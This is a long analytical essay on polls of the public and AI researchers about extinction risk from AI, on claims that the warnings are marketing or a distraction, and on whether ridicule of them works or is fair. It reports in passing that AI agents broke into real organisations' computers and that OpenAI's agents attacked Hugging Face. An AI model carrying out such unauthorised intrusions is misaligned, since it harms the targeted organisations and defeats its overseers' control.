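Many of those who worried were probably not thinking of a machine that escapes human control. When Quinnipiac asked which concerned them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), based on a survey of 2,051 adults from 16 to 18 September, reports that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, but even more worried that people would use the models to harm others. Someone who fears terrorists using AI could tell Quinnipiac that AI threatens human survival and still find the idea of a robot uprising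 laughable.

### Before the latest warnings

Americans were less worried a few years earlier. In April 2023 and again that November, the polling company YouGov (2023) asked how concerned they were about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth". MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* reports a later survey that used almost the same words.

| Date | Adults surveyed | Very or somewhat concerned |
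|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | 20,810 | 46% |
| November 2023 | 1,989 | 43% |
| November–December 2024 | 1,110 | 36% |

In YouGov's second survey, slightly more people were unconcerned (47%) than concerned (43%) about AI ending humanity. A year later, nearly two-thirds were unconcerned or unsure. Most Americans in 2024 were therefore not worried about this, though they did not necessarily find the warnings funny.

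Since 2023, liberals have become more worried and conservatives have not. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals who were concerned rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%.

### "Concerned", "likely" and "most likely"

Someone who says they are "concerned" about an outcome can mean that they think it is fairly probable, or only that it would be terrible. A parent may be very concerned about a stranger kidnapping their child while knowing that this almost never happens. Some of the people who told YouGov they were concerned about extinction may have meant it in the second sense.

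A survey from the same month suggests much less concern. On 14 April 2023, the research organisation Rethink Priorities (2023) polled 2,444 American adults, partly to check and extend a recent YouGov poll. It estimated that 72% of adults worried little or not at all about AI. This is compatible with YouGov's 46%, because people can call a possibility concerning when a pollster raises it but hardly think about it otherwise.

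People may also answer a question about extinction with their general feeling about AI. In March 2026, Quinnipiac University (2026) found that 38% of Americans were very concerned about AI in general. In September, the same share were very concerned about AI threatening human survival, although that is only one of many possible concerns about AI. The match may be a coincidence, since a lot happened in between, but it would make sense if many people respond to the words "AI" and "concerned" without thinking much about the rest of the question.

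Asking what is "likely" avoids the ambiguity, but some people probably say "somewhat likely" when they mean that they can't rule something out. In a 2023 YouGov poll, 44% of Americans thought AI at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, while 70% said this of nuclear weapons and 25% of an alien invasion. It is hard to believe that a quarter of Americans really expected aliens to exterminate them, and if people answer this way about aliens, they may do so about AI too.

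Fewer people name AI when they have to choose between dangers. In August 2025, YouGov (2025) asked 1,128 Americans to pick from a list up to three of the most likely causes of human extinction. Nuclear war came first with 55%, followed by climate change with 34%, a pandemic with 26% and an asteroid with 22%. Robots or AI came fifth with 16%, well ahead of a zombie apocalypse with 3% and aliens with 2%.

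Respondents were limited to three choices, which may partly explain why only 12% of Democrats picked AI, compared with 18% of Republicans. Among Democrats, 56% used one of their choices on climate change, compared with 12% of Republicans. Democrats could therefore have thought AI just as dangerous as Republicans did and still picked it less often, so the gap doesn't necessarily mean that they found the idea sillier.

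Answers also depend on the time frame. Rethink Priorities estimated that 9% of Americans thought it at least moderately likely that AI would cause human extinction within 10 years, and 22% within 50 years. Far more, 67%, thought it at least moderately likely that AI would become more intelligent than people, and only 15% thought it not at all likely. In 2023, then, the public mostly accepted the first of the warning's four steps but doubted its conclusion.

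### Expecting extinction and ranking it low

A person can think that AI might kill everyone without treating it as an urgent problem. Suppose a voter puts the chance at 5% over the next 50 years. Spread evenly, that is about one in a thousand each year, roughly the chance that an American in their twenties will die of any cause in a given year. If her rent is going up next month and she thinks she has a one in ten chance of losing her job this year, she may well tell a pollster that the economy is her main concern. Few people choose their worries by multiplying how likely each outcome is by how bad it would be, though one could argue that extinction would be so much worse that even a tiny chance of it should come first.

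*25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) discusses a survey of 3,008 registered voters, conducted for the magazine The Argument from 29 May to 3 June 2026. In the survey, 27% of voters thought humanity would probably go extinct because of AI, but only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues. A quarter of all voters surveyed thought extinction was likely and didn't put AI in their top two.

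These figures also show that expecting extinction made little difference to people's priorities. Of all voters, 27% expected extinction and 25% expected it but did not rank AI as a top issue, so only about 2% both expected it and ranked AI as a top issue. That is about 7% of those who expected extinction (2 out of 27), compared with about 5% of everyone else (4 out of 73). Rounding makes these numbers rough, but the two groups were clearly similar.

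Jain thinks the danger stays theoretical for voters until they see it in their own lives. That is plausible, and some voters may also think no politician can do anything about it. Others may have said "likely" loosely, as people apparently did about aliens. The ranking also misses some worry about AI, because a voter who expects AI to take her job may choose the economy as her top issue. In June 2026, Pew Research Center found that 71% of American adults expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024.

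"Don't care" is therefore too strong, since someone can rank an issue third and still care about it. In the September Politico poll, 48% of Americans wanted to pause AI development to reduce the risks. In Britain, according to LBC's *Nearly a quarter of Brits cool AI use after 'doomsday' warnings*, the polling firm Opinium found that almost one in four adults said they had stopped using AI or were using it less because of the warnings. People aren't always accurate about why they changed a habit, and most of this group had only cut down. But people who tell a pollster that the warnings affected them probably don't find them ridiculous.

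### Asking researchers for a probability

Surveys of AI researchers also give very different impressions depending on the questions. In 2023 Katja Grace and her colleagues at AI Impacts, an organisation that studies the future of AI, surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at major conferences or in leading journals. They asked some of the researchers for the probability of future AI "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5%. Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction.

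Another group was asked about extinction caused by people's inability to control advanced AI, and its median was 10%. That should not be higher than the median for the broader question, since losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction. The forecasters asked about an invasion of Poland made the same kind of mistake. AI Impacts had found the same two medians in 2022, so the difference was probably not due to chance in who got which question.

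If a few extra words can double a typical answer, the researchers can't have had a precise figure in mind, so their answers are poor estimates of the real probability. The survey is better evidence of how many of them dismiss the danger. Someone who finds extinction by AI absurd would answer zero or very close to it, and most of these researchers didn't.

### Asking researchers what worries them most

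In June and July 2024, a team at University College London asked AI researchers in many countries, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and let them answer in their own words. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 3,718 answers, sorting each into up to three of 51 categories. Malicious use was the most common worry, appearing in 10.6% of answers, followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%). Existential risk appeared in 3.4%, or about 126 people's answers.

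Some answers were openly dismissive. One researcher worried that people see AI as evil in itself, "as if we lived in a sci-fi movie". Another feared what people would do with fairly stupid AI and was not worried about a rogue superintelligence like Skynet. Hype was a more common worry (5.1%) than existential risk.

In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, an article for the research programme Responsible AI UK, Karanam answers "Our survey suggests not". But the survey asked for people's greatest worry, and someone can be concerned about several things. Karanam, who did most of the sorting of answers into categories, points out that the 3.4% for existential risk isn't the full story, because a larger group (4.0%) worried about controlling advanced AI or aligning it with human values. Another 1.0% worried about the loss of human agency. The three categories together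 come to at most 8.4%, since one answer can be in more than one category. This is still a small minority, but it is much closer to the figure for the leading worry than 3.4% is.

O'Donovan and colleagues in London also criticise AI Impacts for asking researchers to predict the future, objecting that this treats them as having privileged knowledge that nobody has. They say the question reveals little about how uncertain researchers are or how much they disagree, and gives them no chance to describe the risks in another way. They note that an organisation focused on existential risk ran the survey, and they direct readers to a response by Grace about the methods of both surveys.

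The criticism is fair if people treat the 5% as a scientific estimate of the risk. But asking for a probability doesn't require believing that researchers can predict the future. The answers show how seriously each researcher takes the possibility, which is worth knowing even if they are all wrong. The range of answers also shows considerable disagreement, contrary to the objection. If the question were open, a researcher who gives extinction a 20% chance but worries more about misinformation could give the same answer as one who thinks extinction is absurd.

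If 100 researchers all put the chance of extinction at 10% but named misinformation as their greatest worry, because they thought it was certain to do harm, AI Impacts would report a median of 10% and the London team would report that nobody named existential risk. Both surveys would be accurate, because the first shows how many researchers dismiss extinction and the second shows how many put it above every other problem. The London result is good evidence against the idea that most AI researchers are preoccupied with extinction, but it can't show that they find the idea laughable.

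The results of both surveys depend on who chose to reply. The London team invited 99,516 authors and got 4,260 usable responses, about 4%. It ran its survey in 2024, before AI agents had broken into the computers of real organisations, and researchers might answer differently now.

### Who the doubters are

Researchers who doubt that AGI will arrive are also more likely to doubt that AI will cause extinction. In the London survey, 51% agreed that AGI was inevitable and 24% disagreed. Of those who thought it inevitable, 5% named existential risk or alignment as a worry and 2% named hype. Of those who didn't, 1% named existential risk or alignment and 10% named hype. O'Donovan and colleagues also cite a survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, in which 76% thought AGI was unlikely to come from scaling up current methods. A researcher who believes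 this may reject the warning because it seems premature, without having any view on whether people could control an AGI.

In two polls of the public, people more familiar with AI were more likely to be concerned about it. In YouGov's 2023 poll, 63% of those who used AI tools somewhat or very often were at least somewhat concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of those who never used them. MarketingProfs reports a similar difference in late 2024, when 49% of people who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned, compared with 36% of all respondents. This fits Field's finding about experts, though here too worried people may simply take more interest in the subject. People who say they know a great deal may also overrate their knowledge.

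In 2026 YouGov asked Americans about their concern that "a technology" could end the human race, without naming AI. Among people who had worked in the technology industry, 43% were concerned and 51% were not. Among all Americans, 41% were concerned and 45% were not. The results differ mostly because fewer people from the industry were undecided.

The evidence about politics is mixed. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53% of Democrats but only 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. But CBS News found in the same month that views didn't closely follow age or party, and Clearer Thinking found no statistically significant effect of politics on overall concern about AI. In the Politico poll, according to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), 17% of both Republicans and Democrats thought AI would almost certainly destroy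 humanity, and 61% of Republicans and about 70% of Democrats saw at least a moderate risk. Republicans are somewhat more likely to be unworried, but most of them don't dismiss the danger.

None of these figures shows how many people find the warnings funny. YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 Americans in the spring how they felt about advances in AI, and 54% chose "cautious", 38% "skeptical", 23% "scared" and 11% "indifferent", but "amused" was not an option. The people who see no risk may include some who find the warnings hilarious and others who have never thought much about them.

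These pollsters also didn't ask people how many others they think share their opinions, a question Sparkman and colleagues asked about climate policy. So the results can't show whether Americans know how common the worry is.

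## Are the warnings a sales pitch or a distraction?

Many critics scorn warnings about AI without denying that a machine might someday escape human control. Some say that talk of doom is marketing, because a product that could end the world must be very powerful. Others say that it draws attention away from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions, fraud and lost work. People often make both charges together, but either could be true without the other. Frightening talk could help a company sell its product without distracting anyone, and a philosopher with nothing to sell could still distract a parliament from present harms.

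### How fear could sell a product

Lee Vinsel, a professor of science, technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts a company's boasts and turns them into warnings. A presenter at Vice said more bluntly that people tell you a technology could ruin us all "when they're selling something".

After 2016, many people feared that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had used Facebook to swing elections. The journalist Joseph Bernstein pointed out that this alarm helped Facebook, since advertisers would love a machine that can persuade anyone of anything. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who writes about panics over technology, applied his point to OpenAI in Techdirt's *The AI Doomers’ Playbook*, arguing that a machine that might become superintelligent would be just as attractive to investors and future employees.

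Michael Serazio, a professor of communication at Boston College, makes a version of the sales-pitch charge that is hard to refute. In *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (Serazio, October 2026), he argued that AI companies need enormous sums of money and can justify them only by selling the most powerful technology in history. If AI can wipe out civilization, he wrote, "it can surely handle some work emails". He thinks the warnings help to sell AI whether or not the speakers intend it, but he doesn't accuse anyone of lying, and he accepts that the danger may be real as well.

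Other critics stress how the press treats these warnings. Philip Ball wrote in Prospect that people who promote AI and people who fear it are less different than they seem, because both proclaim its awesome power. The linguist Emily Bender told him that reporters greet people from the industry with wide-eyed credulity and put critics in a "sceptics box". Marx (2026) says in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World* that stories of escaping AI agents attract press coverage and impress investors.

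The timing of the latest warnings gives these critics some support. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger publicly estimated the risk weeks before a share sale that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion, and that many people took his estimate as either a blunder or "a calculated dose of fear marketing".

Critics can also point to an old false alarm. In 2019 OpenAI held back its language model GPT-2 because it was supposedly too dangerous to release. The company later released it, and little happened except that people became more curious about OpenAI. A Straits Times columnist recalled the episode in *AI’s doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing*, published in April 2026 after Anthropic restricted access to Mythos, a model that finds flaws in software. The columnist admitted that Anthropic's evidence was unsettling but still detected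 "the strong whiff of a marketing strategy". Three months later, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The agents weren't Anthropic's, but the attack would have surprised anyone who had learned from GPT-2 to treat such warnings as publicity.

### What companies gain and lose

Investors don't seem to mind the warnings. Peck (2026), in *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries*, called the prospect of an apocalypse "surprisingly bullish". But investors may be buying despite the warnings, because they expect large profits. Investment in generative AI rose nearly eightfold after 2022, to $25.2 billion, while talk of extinction was spreading. Swoboda and colleagues found no evidence that the talk caused the rise. They think ChatGPT probably explains both, since it excited investors and frightened other people.

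Companies might also gain if governments responded with rules that only rich companies could afford to follow. But a frightened government could just as easily restrict the rich companies, so Swoboda and colleagues consider fear a risky strategy. They add that tobacco and energy executives usually played down the dangers of their products.

Frightening customers is risky too. *AI has the worst sales pitch I've ever seen* (Smith, 2026) compares AI to a microwave oven, sold door to door, that cooks food perfectly but paralyses the family and has a 2% to 25% chance of destroying the human race. Smith would show the salesman out and call the FBI. The numbers come from Sam Altman of OpenAI, who once put the risk of extinction at about 2%, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who has put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25%. Some Britons told Opinium that the warnings had put them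 off AI. Capital Brief's *AI leaders can’t sell doom and expect applause* describes the founders of AI companies as baffled that the public takes them at their word.

Serazio's own research suggests that companies don't expect fear to win over customers. He studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found themes such as efficiency and empowerment. In his examples, AI organises a book club and writes a child's fan letter. If fear helps companies promote AI, it probably does so among investors and recruits.

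Companies also try to stop some warnings. In 2024, whistleblowers complained to the American financial regulator that OpenAI used restrictive agreements to keep employees from reporting safety risks to authorities. The complaint is hard to reconcile with the idea that companies welcome all talk of danger, but it fits a narrower version of the marketing charge. A company may welcome vague talk about how powerful its future products will be and still want to hide a specific failure in a product it sells today.

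### People with nothing to sell

Turing, Wiener and Good warned about advanced AI decades before there was an AI industry to promote, and Russell and Bostrom did so before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. The companies can't have invented the argument as advertising, though they may have used it that way later.

Others have given up jobs or risked money to speak out. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could speak more freely. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to promise not to criticise it, although he expected the refusal to cost him shares worth about $1.7 million. OpenAI later let former employees keep their shares. Fortune (2026) counted Jacob Coxon's resignation as at least the fifth notable departure or mass statement over safety at the leading companies since 2023.

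Weiss-Blatt thinks that campaigners without an AI product are worse than Altman, because panic is their product and source of income. She calls this "Panic-as-a-Business" and notes that Elon Musk's foundation supplied about 3.5 million of the 4 million euros in the 2021 budget of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extinction risks from AI.

She is right that people can have an interest in a warning without selling AI. But nearly everyone who works on a subject for a living has such an interest, including doctors who warn about smoking. The critics have one too. Marx, for example, made the marketing charge in an article for paying subscribers. And if working for a technology company discredits people who warn about extinction, it should also discredit the technology company employees who play down the risk. Nick Clegg, then a senior executive at Meta, said that AI's current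 problems deserve our full attention, and a vice president at Google co-wrote one of the best-argued versions of the distraction charge.

### What a motive can and can't show

A mechanic who says your brakes are worn will make money if you believe him, but that doesn't affect whether they are worn. His motive hardly matters if he shows you the worn pads. But if you can't inspect them, you have to rely on his word, so it is reasonable to ask what he gains.

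People can check some warnings about AI for themselves but have to take others on trust. Anyone can inspect the four steps of the argument, but most people can't check Hubinger's estimate and would be trusting his judgement. Ball is right to complain that journalists took such claims on trust, assuming that the people who make the technology must know best.

A calculation shows how much a motive should matter when people have only someone's word. Suppose you think a danger has a 10% chance of being real, which is odds of 1 to 9. To update the odds after a warning, multiply them by this ratio:

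chance of the warning if the danger is real ÷ chance of the warning if it isn't

All the figures here are invented:

- A neutral expert would give the warning 80% of the time if the danger were real and 20% if it weren't. The ratio is 4, so the odds become 4 to 9, or about 31%.
- A salesman who profits from fear would give it 90% of the time in either case. The ratio is 1, so your estimate stays at 10%.
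- An executive who would lose money by warning people would do so 20% of the time if the danger were real and 1% if it weren't. The ratio is 20, so the odds become 20 to 9, or about 69%.

The salesman's motive makes his warning worthless as evidence, but it doesn't make the danger less likely. Someone who thought the danger was 10% likely before hearing the warning has no reason to lower that to zero because "they would say that."

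People give up money for mistaken beliefs fairly often, as some do when they join cults. The executive's figure of 1% is therefore too low, and the ratio for a sacrifice like Kokotajlo's should probably be well below 20.

### The case that doom is a distraction

Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna described the warnings as a distraction in *Scientific American* in 2023, under a title calling for a focus on real harm over "end-of-humanity hype". Price reports that a *Nature* editorial that year called fearmongering about existential risk "not constructive". *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that the British House of Lords has said apocalyptic fears are exaggerated and must not distract policymakers from nearer dangers such as cyber attacks and child abuse material. The Lords added that catastrophic risks can't be ruled out.

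Vinsel thinks academic critics of technology have a similar problem. In a 2024 essay summarised in NEPC's *Start Where the Pain Is*, he complains that they denounce technology's harms and then study whatever new invention people are excited about, even if hardly anyone uses it yet.

Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, who include a Google vice president, make one version of the charge that the warnings are a distraction. They argue that governments can pass only so many laws a year, researchers can study only so many problems, and people tend to look where others are looking. They add that a rule written for one danger can make another worse. A ban on publishing models, for example, might keep a dangerous system from spreading, but it could also make AI less transparent and protect monopolies. They object only to making extinction risk a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear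 war, and don't want research on it to stop.

Their argument depends on how likely extinction is. They compare it to an asteroid strike, which is so improbable that people sensibly spend little on preventing it. They also reject any calculation that treats extinction as infinitely bad, since even the tiniest risk would then outweigh everything else. But people can worry about extinction without treating it as infinitely bad. If AI had a one in a thousand chance of killing all eight billion people alive, the expected number of deaths would be eight million. If the chance were one in a billion, it would be eight. Diverting money from the fight against fraud would look sensible in the first case and absurd in the second. So anyone who calls the warnings a distraction has already assumed that the danger is small, and still needs an argument that it is.

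### An experiment with headlines

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether warnings about extinction make people worry less about present harms. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. One group read five news headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. Other groups read about present harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* to keep the writing style the same across groups.

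Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how significant the impact would be. The table shows how much the extinction headlines changed the average ratings. An asterisk marks a result that is unlikely to be due to chance, even after correction for the large number of tests.

| What people rated | February: 3,000 in the US | May: 1,500 in each country | June: 4,800 in the US |
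|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe (1–5) | +0.28* | not asked | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause present harms (1–5) | +0.18* | not asked | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of present harms (1–10) | not reported | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of present harms (1–10) | not reported | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines made people think AI more capable of causing catastrophe, but they didn't consistently reduce concern about anything else. If the distraction charge were true of these readers, the six results in the last three rows should be negative. Only one is, and the only one with an asterisk is positive. In every group, people thought AI more likely to cause present harms than existential ones.

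The largest change in the table is a drop in May, when people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The corrected probability of getting such a result by chance was 0.051, just above the usual limit of 0.05. There was no such drop in the larger June experiment, so the May result may have been a fluke. Another possible explanation is that present harms, such as losing a job, seem smaller to people who have just read about human extinction.

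The participants in these experiments read five headlines once and answered straight away, whereas the public has heard such warnings for years. They also rated each danger separately, so they could give them all a ten. But attention is limited, and a newspaper has only one front page. The experiments therefore show that people can worry about two things at once, but not that institutions will act on both. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how people treat chatbots as human, similarly counts the result as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and the attention of regulators.

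### Legislators and funders

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) make the critics' case about institutions in the journal *AI and Ethics*. They reviewed 81 academic papers on existential risk from AI and found that hardly any discussed what an uncontrollable AI would depend on, such as chips, investment, political conditions and the companies that own the infrastructure. They call scenarios of uncontrollable AI "wishful worries", a borrowed phrase for problems it would be nice to have instead of the real ones. Their checklist for readers includes whether an author has a personal, financial or political interest in drawing attention to AI.

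Bareis and colleagues argue that these scenarios already influence policy. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated a warning about "the risk of extinction from AI" in a speech to the European Parliament. A year later Yoshua Bengio became chair of a group helping to write the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. In California, a bill called SB 1047 would have required safety tests and made companies liable for catastrophic harm. The researchers reason that politicians have limited attention, so any they give to one future must be taken from something else.

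Their examples show that politicians have listened to the warnings, but not that they neglected anything as a result. Bareis and colleagues also say that the investor Marc Andreessen helped to put existential risk at the centre of American policy, which is puzzling because he is well known for ridiculing fears of AI doom.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, partly because it focused on the largest models and overlooked smaller ones. In the same period he signed several bills on present problems such as deepfakes. Swoboda and colleagues cite this, along with steady or growing public interest in AI ethics, as a sign that present harms are still getting attention. One of the paper's seven authors works for the Future of Life Institute, so their interests also deserve scrutiny, though anyone can check which bills Newsom signed.

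The warnings could still be a distraction even if attention to present harms is growing. Suppose a foundation spends $10 million a year on AI, including $8 million on bias and fraud. After the warnings, it spends $30 million, including $12 million on bias and fraud. Spending on these present harms has risen by half, but its share of the budget has fallen from 80% to 40%. If the budget grew only because donors feared extinction, the warnings brought in more money for all of the foundation's AI work, including bias and fraud. If the budget would have grown anyway and kept the old shares, bias and fraud would have received $24 million, so the warnings cost them $12 million. The foundation's accounts would look the same in both cases, so an investigator would also need to know what the donors would have done without the warnings.

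## Does ridicule change minds, and can it be a fair answer?

*Changing Conspiracy Beliefs through Rationality and Ridiculing* (Orosz, Krekó and colleagues, 2016) tested whether ridicule could weaken a belief as effectively as argument. In the autumn of 2014, the psychologists recruited 813 members of a Hungarian survey panel, played them a conspiracy theory over the internet, and then tried to persuade them not to believe it. They analysed the answers of the 709 who listened to the end.

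The first recording lasted four and a half minutes. It blamed Hungary's troubles on greedy bankers, a parasitic European Union and Jews who secretly ran the world. Participants rated how far they agreed with eight statements based on it. Each then heard one of four further recordings, chosen at random:

- A rational reply used figures to show where the theory went wrong.
- A mocking reply went after the same logical flaws, but made fun of them and of people who believe such things, including those who believe in lizard men.
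- An empathetic reply asked listeners to feel for the people whom the theory blamed, and compared Jews with the persecuted early Christians.
- A weather forecast gave the researchers a group for comparison.

Everyone then rated the eight statements again. The table gives the effects in standard deviations, a measure of the spread in people's scores.

| Second recording | Fall in belief from before to after | Belief afterwards, compared with the weather group |
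|---|---|---|
| Rational reply | 0.13 | 0.27 lower |
| Mocking reply | 0.11 | 0.20 lower |
| Empathetic reply | 0.05 | 0.10 lower |
| Weather forecast | none | – |

The rational and mocking replies each lowered belief by about three points on a scale from 8 to 88. The fall after the empathetic reply could easily have been due to chance.

The experiment gives little reason to rank either argument or mockery above the other. The rational reply does look better in the last column, where the mocking reply's lead over the weather forecast narrowly misses the usual standard for statistical significance (p = 0.059). But nearly half of each reply's lead over the forecast in that column existed before anyone heard a reply, because the weather group happened to start out slightly more convinced.

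It also can't show what the jokes contributed, because the mocking speech attacked the theory's logic too, and that criticism alone may explain the whole change in belief. To find out, the psychologists would have needed a recording with mockery of believers but no reasons. They also measured belief only minutes later, so nobody knows whether the change lasted a week.

Orosz and colleagues suggest that mockery works because nobody wants to belong to a laughable group. Their example is Stetson Kennedy, who exposed the secret handshakes and passwords of the Ku Klux Klan in the 1940s. They write that recruitment fell to zero within two weeks. The example is shaky, since later researchers found that Kennedy had embellished his account of his work against the Klan.

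If their explanation is right, mockery should weaken true beliefs as well as false ones, because people can be embarrassed to be associated with others who hold a belief whether or not it is true. The psychologists tested only a false belief, which had nothing to do with AI. The other experiments on mockery and humor described below concern health, climate change and the news, so applying their results to warnings about AI is extrapolation.

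### Jokes that people enjoy and ignore

Small effects are normal in this kind of research, so a mocking speech that moves people three points is not unusually weak. *The efficacy of interventions in reducing belief in conspiracy theories*, a 2023 review, covers experiments that put people in a certain frame of mind before showing them a conspiracy theory. Most reduced belief, but usually only a little.

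*Humor in Social Media Health Communication*, a 2026 review, describes experiments in which funny corrections made people less likely to believe false claims about contraception and the HPV vaccine. Another 2026 review, *The Role of Humor in Inoculation Theory*, reports that humor can make people less resistant to persuasion on touchy subjects such as vaccination.

The second review also describes an "inoculation" experiment about climate change. In such experiments, researchers show people a weakened version of a misleading message, along with a refutation, so that they will recognise the trick when they meet it later. This one dealt with a petition claiming that many scientists had declared global warming a hoax. The researchers pointed out that its signatories included "Charles Darwin" and "Dr Geri Halliwell", who shares a name with one of the Spice Girls. These names were both the joke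 and the refutation, because they showed that nobody had checked the list. The experiment therefore can't show whether people would have responded just as well to a serious version.

But a joke can undermine its own message. In a 2024 experiment, *The underlying mechanisms of the persuasiveness of different types of satirical news*, people who read humorous satire found it funnier than people who read a version without the humor, which made them more likely to agree with it. They also took it less seriously, which made them less likely to agree. These opposing effects hid any overall gain. Someone who mocks a warning about killer robots may amuse people who then disregard the criticism, and someone who delivers the warning with a joke runs the same risk.

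*Comparing beliefs in falsehoods based on satiric and non-satiric news* describes research suggesting that people who dislike seeing their own side mocked sometimes avoid the discomfort by reading the satire as an endorsement.

Mockery can also harden its targets in their beliefs. *‘I think youtube’s turning me into a flat earther’*, a 2025 study of former conspiracy theorists, concludes that laughter is a poor way to debunk such beliefs because it may put believers on the defensive. Former believers know what it is like to be mocked, but they may not be the best judges of what changed their minds, since few people like to say they dropped a belief because others laughed at it.

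The Hungarian result and this one could both be right. Most of the Hungarians were not committed believers, and the speech made fun of other people. Mockery might draw the undecided away from a belief while making its firmest holders more stubborn. Orosz and colleagues considered this possibility too, but found no significant difference when they compared strong and weak believers. If the pattern does hold for AI, jokes about doom would have little effect on the researchers who give the warnings and more on people who have only just heard of the warnings.

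### Shaftesbury's test

Whether mockery works and whether it is fair are separate questions. The third Earl of Shaftesbury gave the classic defence of mockery in *Sensus communis*, an essay he published anonymously in London in 1709. He had praised raillery, or good-humored teasing, to a friend who was surprised that so serious a man approved of it.

Shaftesbury argued that people should look at an opinion in every light, including ridicule, because "that which can be shewn only in a certain Light, is questionable". People who forbid jokes about a belief may be protecting one that would not survive inspection. He noticed that such people happily mock everyone else's opinions, and he asked whether that was fair. In an earlier letter, which Liberty Fund's *Shaftesbury on the True Test of Bravery* quotes, he imagined someone objecting that certain subjects are too grave for laughter. He answered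 that we should first find out "whether they are really grave or no".

He also thought that solemnity helps bad arguments, because a speaker with a stern face and a lofty tone can get away with reasoning that would fail in relaxed conversation, where a listener can interrupt. This seems true of some talk about AI, where a quiet, formal manner discourages people from asking how a speaker arrived at his probability that the world will end.

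The objection is that people can laugh at anything. Isaac Watts, the clergyman and hymn writer, could not see how exposing a believer to laughter would help us judge his faith "any better than if he were scourged". He compared the jeers of a theatre to the pillory and the whipping post. A whipping hurts whether the victim is right or wrong, so the crowd learns nothing from it about his opinions, and Watts thought the same of jeers. The dispute went on for decades. In 1751 John Brown devoted one of his *Essays on the Characteristics* to ridicule "considered as a Test of Truth".

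Shaftesbury had part of an answer. In *Sensus Communis* he credits an ancient sage, the Greek orator Gorgias, with the saying that a subject which can't bear raillery is suspicious, and that a jest which can't bear "a serious Examination" is false wit. (The Latin version in his footnote is more cynical. It merely advises a speaker to dispel seriousness with laughter and laughter with seriousness, which is a way to win a debate whether or not one is right.)

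The second half of the saying defends him against Watts, but it also gives ridicule a smaller role than "test of truth" suggests. If a joke has to pass a serious examination before it counts, then the examination decides the matter, and the joke only prompts it. That is still useful where awe or good manners have kept people from examining a claim at all.

Shaftesbury also limited his defence to the freedom that friends take with each other in private, when they "know one another perfectly well", though people who quote him tend to leave this out. He did not think anyone should laugh at the public to its face, and he disliked talk that denies others their turn to speak. By that standard, two colleagues can fairly joke about AI doom if they go on to argue about it, but it would be unfair for a conference speaker to aim the same joke at a student in the audience.

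### "Ridicule as praxis"

Emily Bender and Alex Hanna, who had called talk of extinction a distraction, disagree with Shaftesbury about public mockery. Since 2022 they have hosted the podcast *Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000*, named after a television show in which a man and his robot friends heckle bad films. They read out inflated claims about AI and make fun of them. They call this "ridicule as praxis", meaning a way of putting their criticism into practice.

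Bender and Hanna explained why they ridicule AI hype to Justin Hendrix (2023), in *Your Guides Through the Hellscape of AI Hype*. Bender repeated a journalist's remark that nobody gets paid to combat hype while lots of people get paid to produce it. Other people had told them to start by admitting how impressive the technology is, and Hanna replied that it already has "legions of celebrators". Bender also had a practical reason, because she had found a long blog post so bad that taking it apart in writing would have been too tiring, but doing it aloud with a friend sounded like fun. Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000's *Building Worlds Through Better Reading (with Reo Eveleth)* (2025) opens with a promise of "catharsis" and a reminder to always read the footnotes.

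Two years later they published *The AI Con*, a book that The Guardian called "refreshingly sarcastic", according to Hendrix's *Taking on the AI Con* (2025). *Recognizing AI Hype and How People Can Fight Back* (2025), a This Is Hell! interview about the book, defends ridicule on the grounds that someone has to point out that "the emperor wears no clothes". It describes the products as "text extrusion machines", not an incredible new technology, and their output as "mid", or mediocre.

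These remarks suggest a stronger argument for ridicule than the two of them spell out. When a newspaper arranges a serious debate about whether a chatbot has feelings, readers come away thinking the question is open, even if the sceptic wins. Laughing at the claim avoids giving that impression. Ridicule can also make it harder for a company to raise money on the awe its products inspire.

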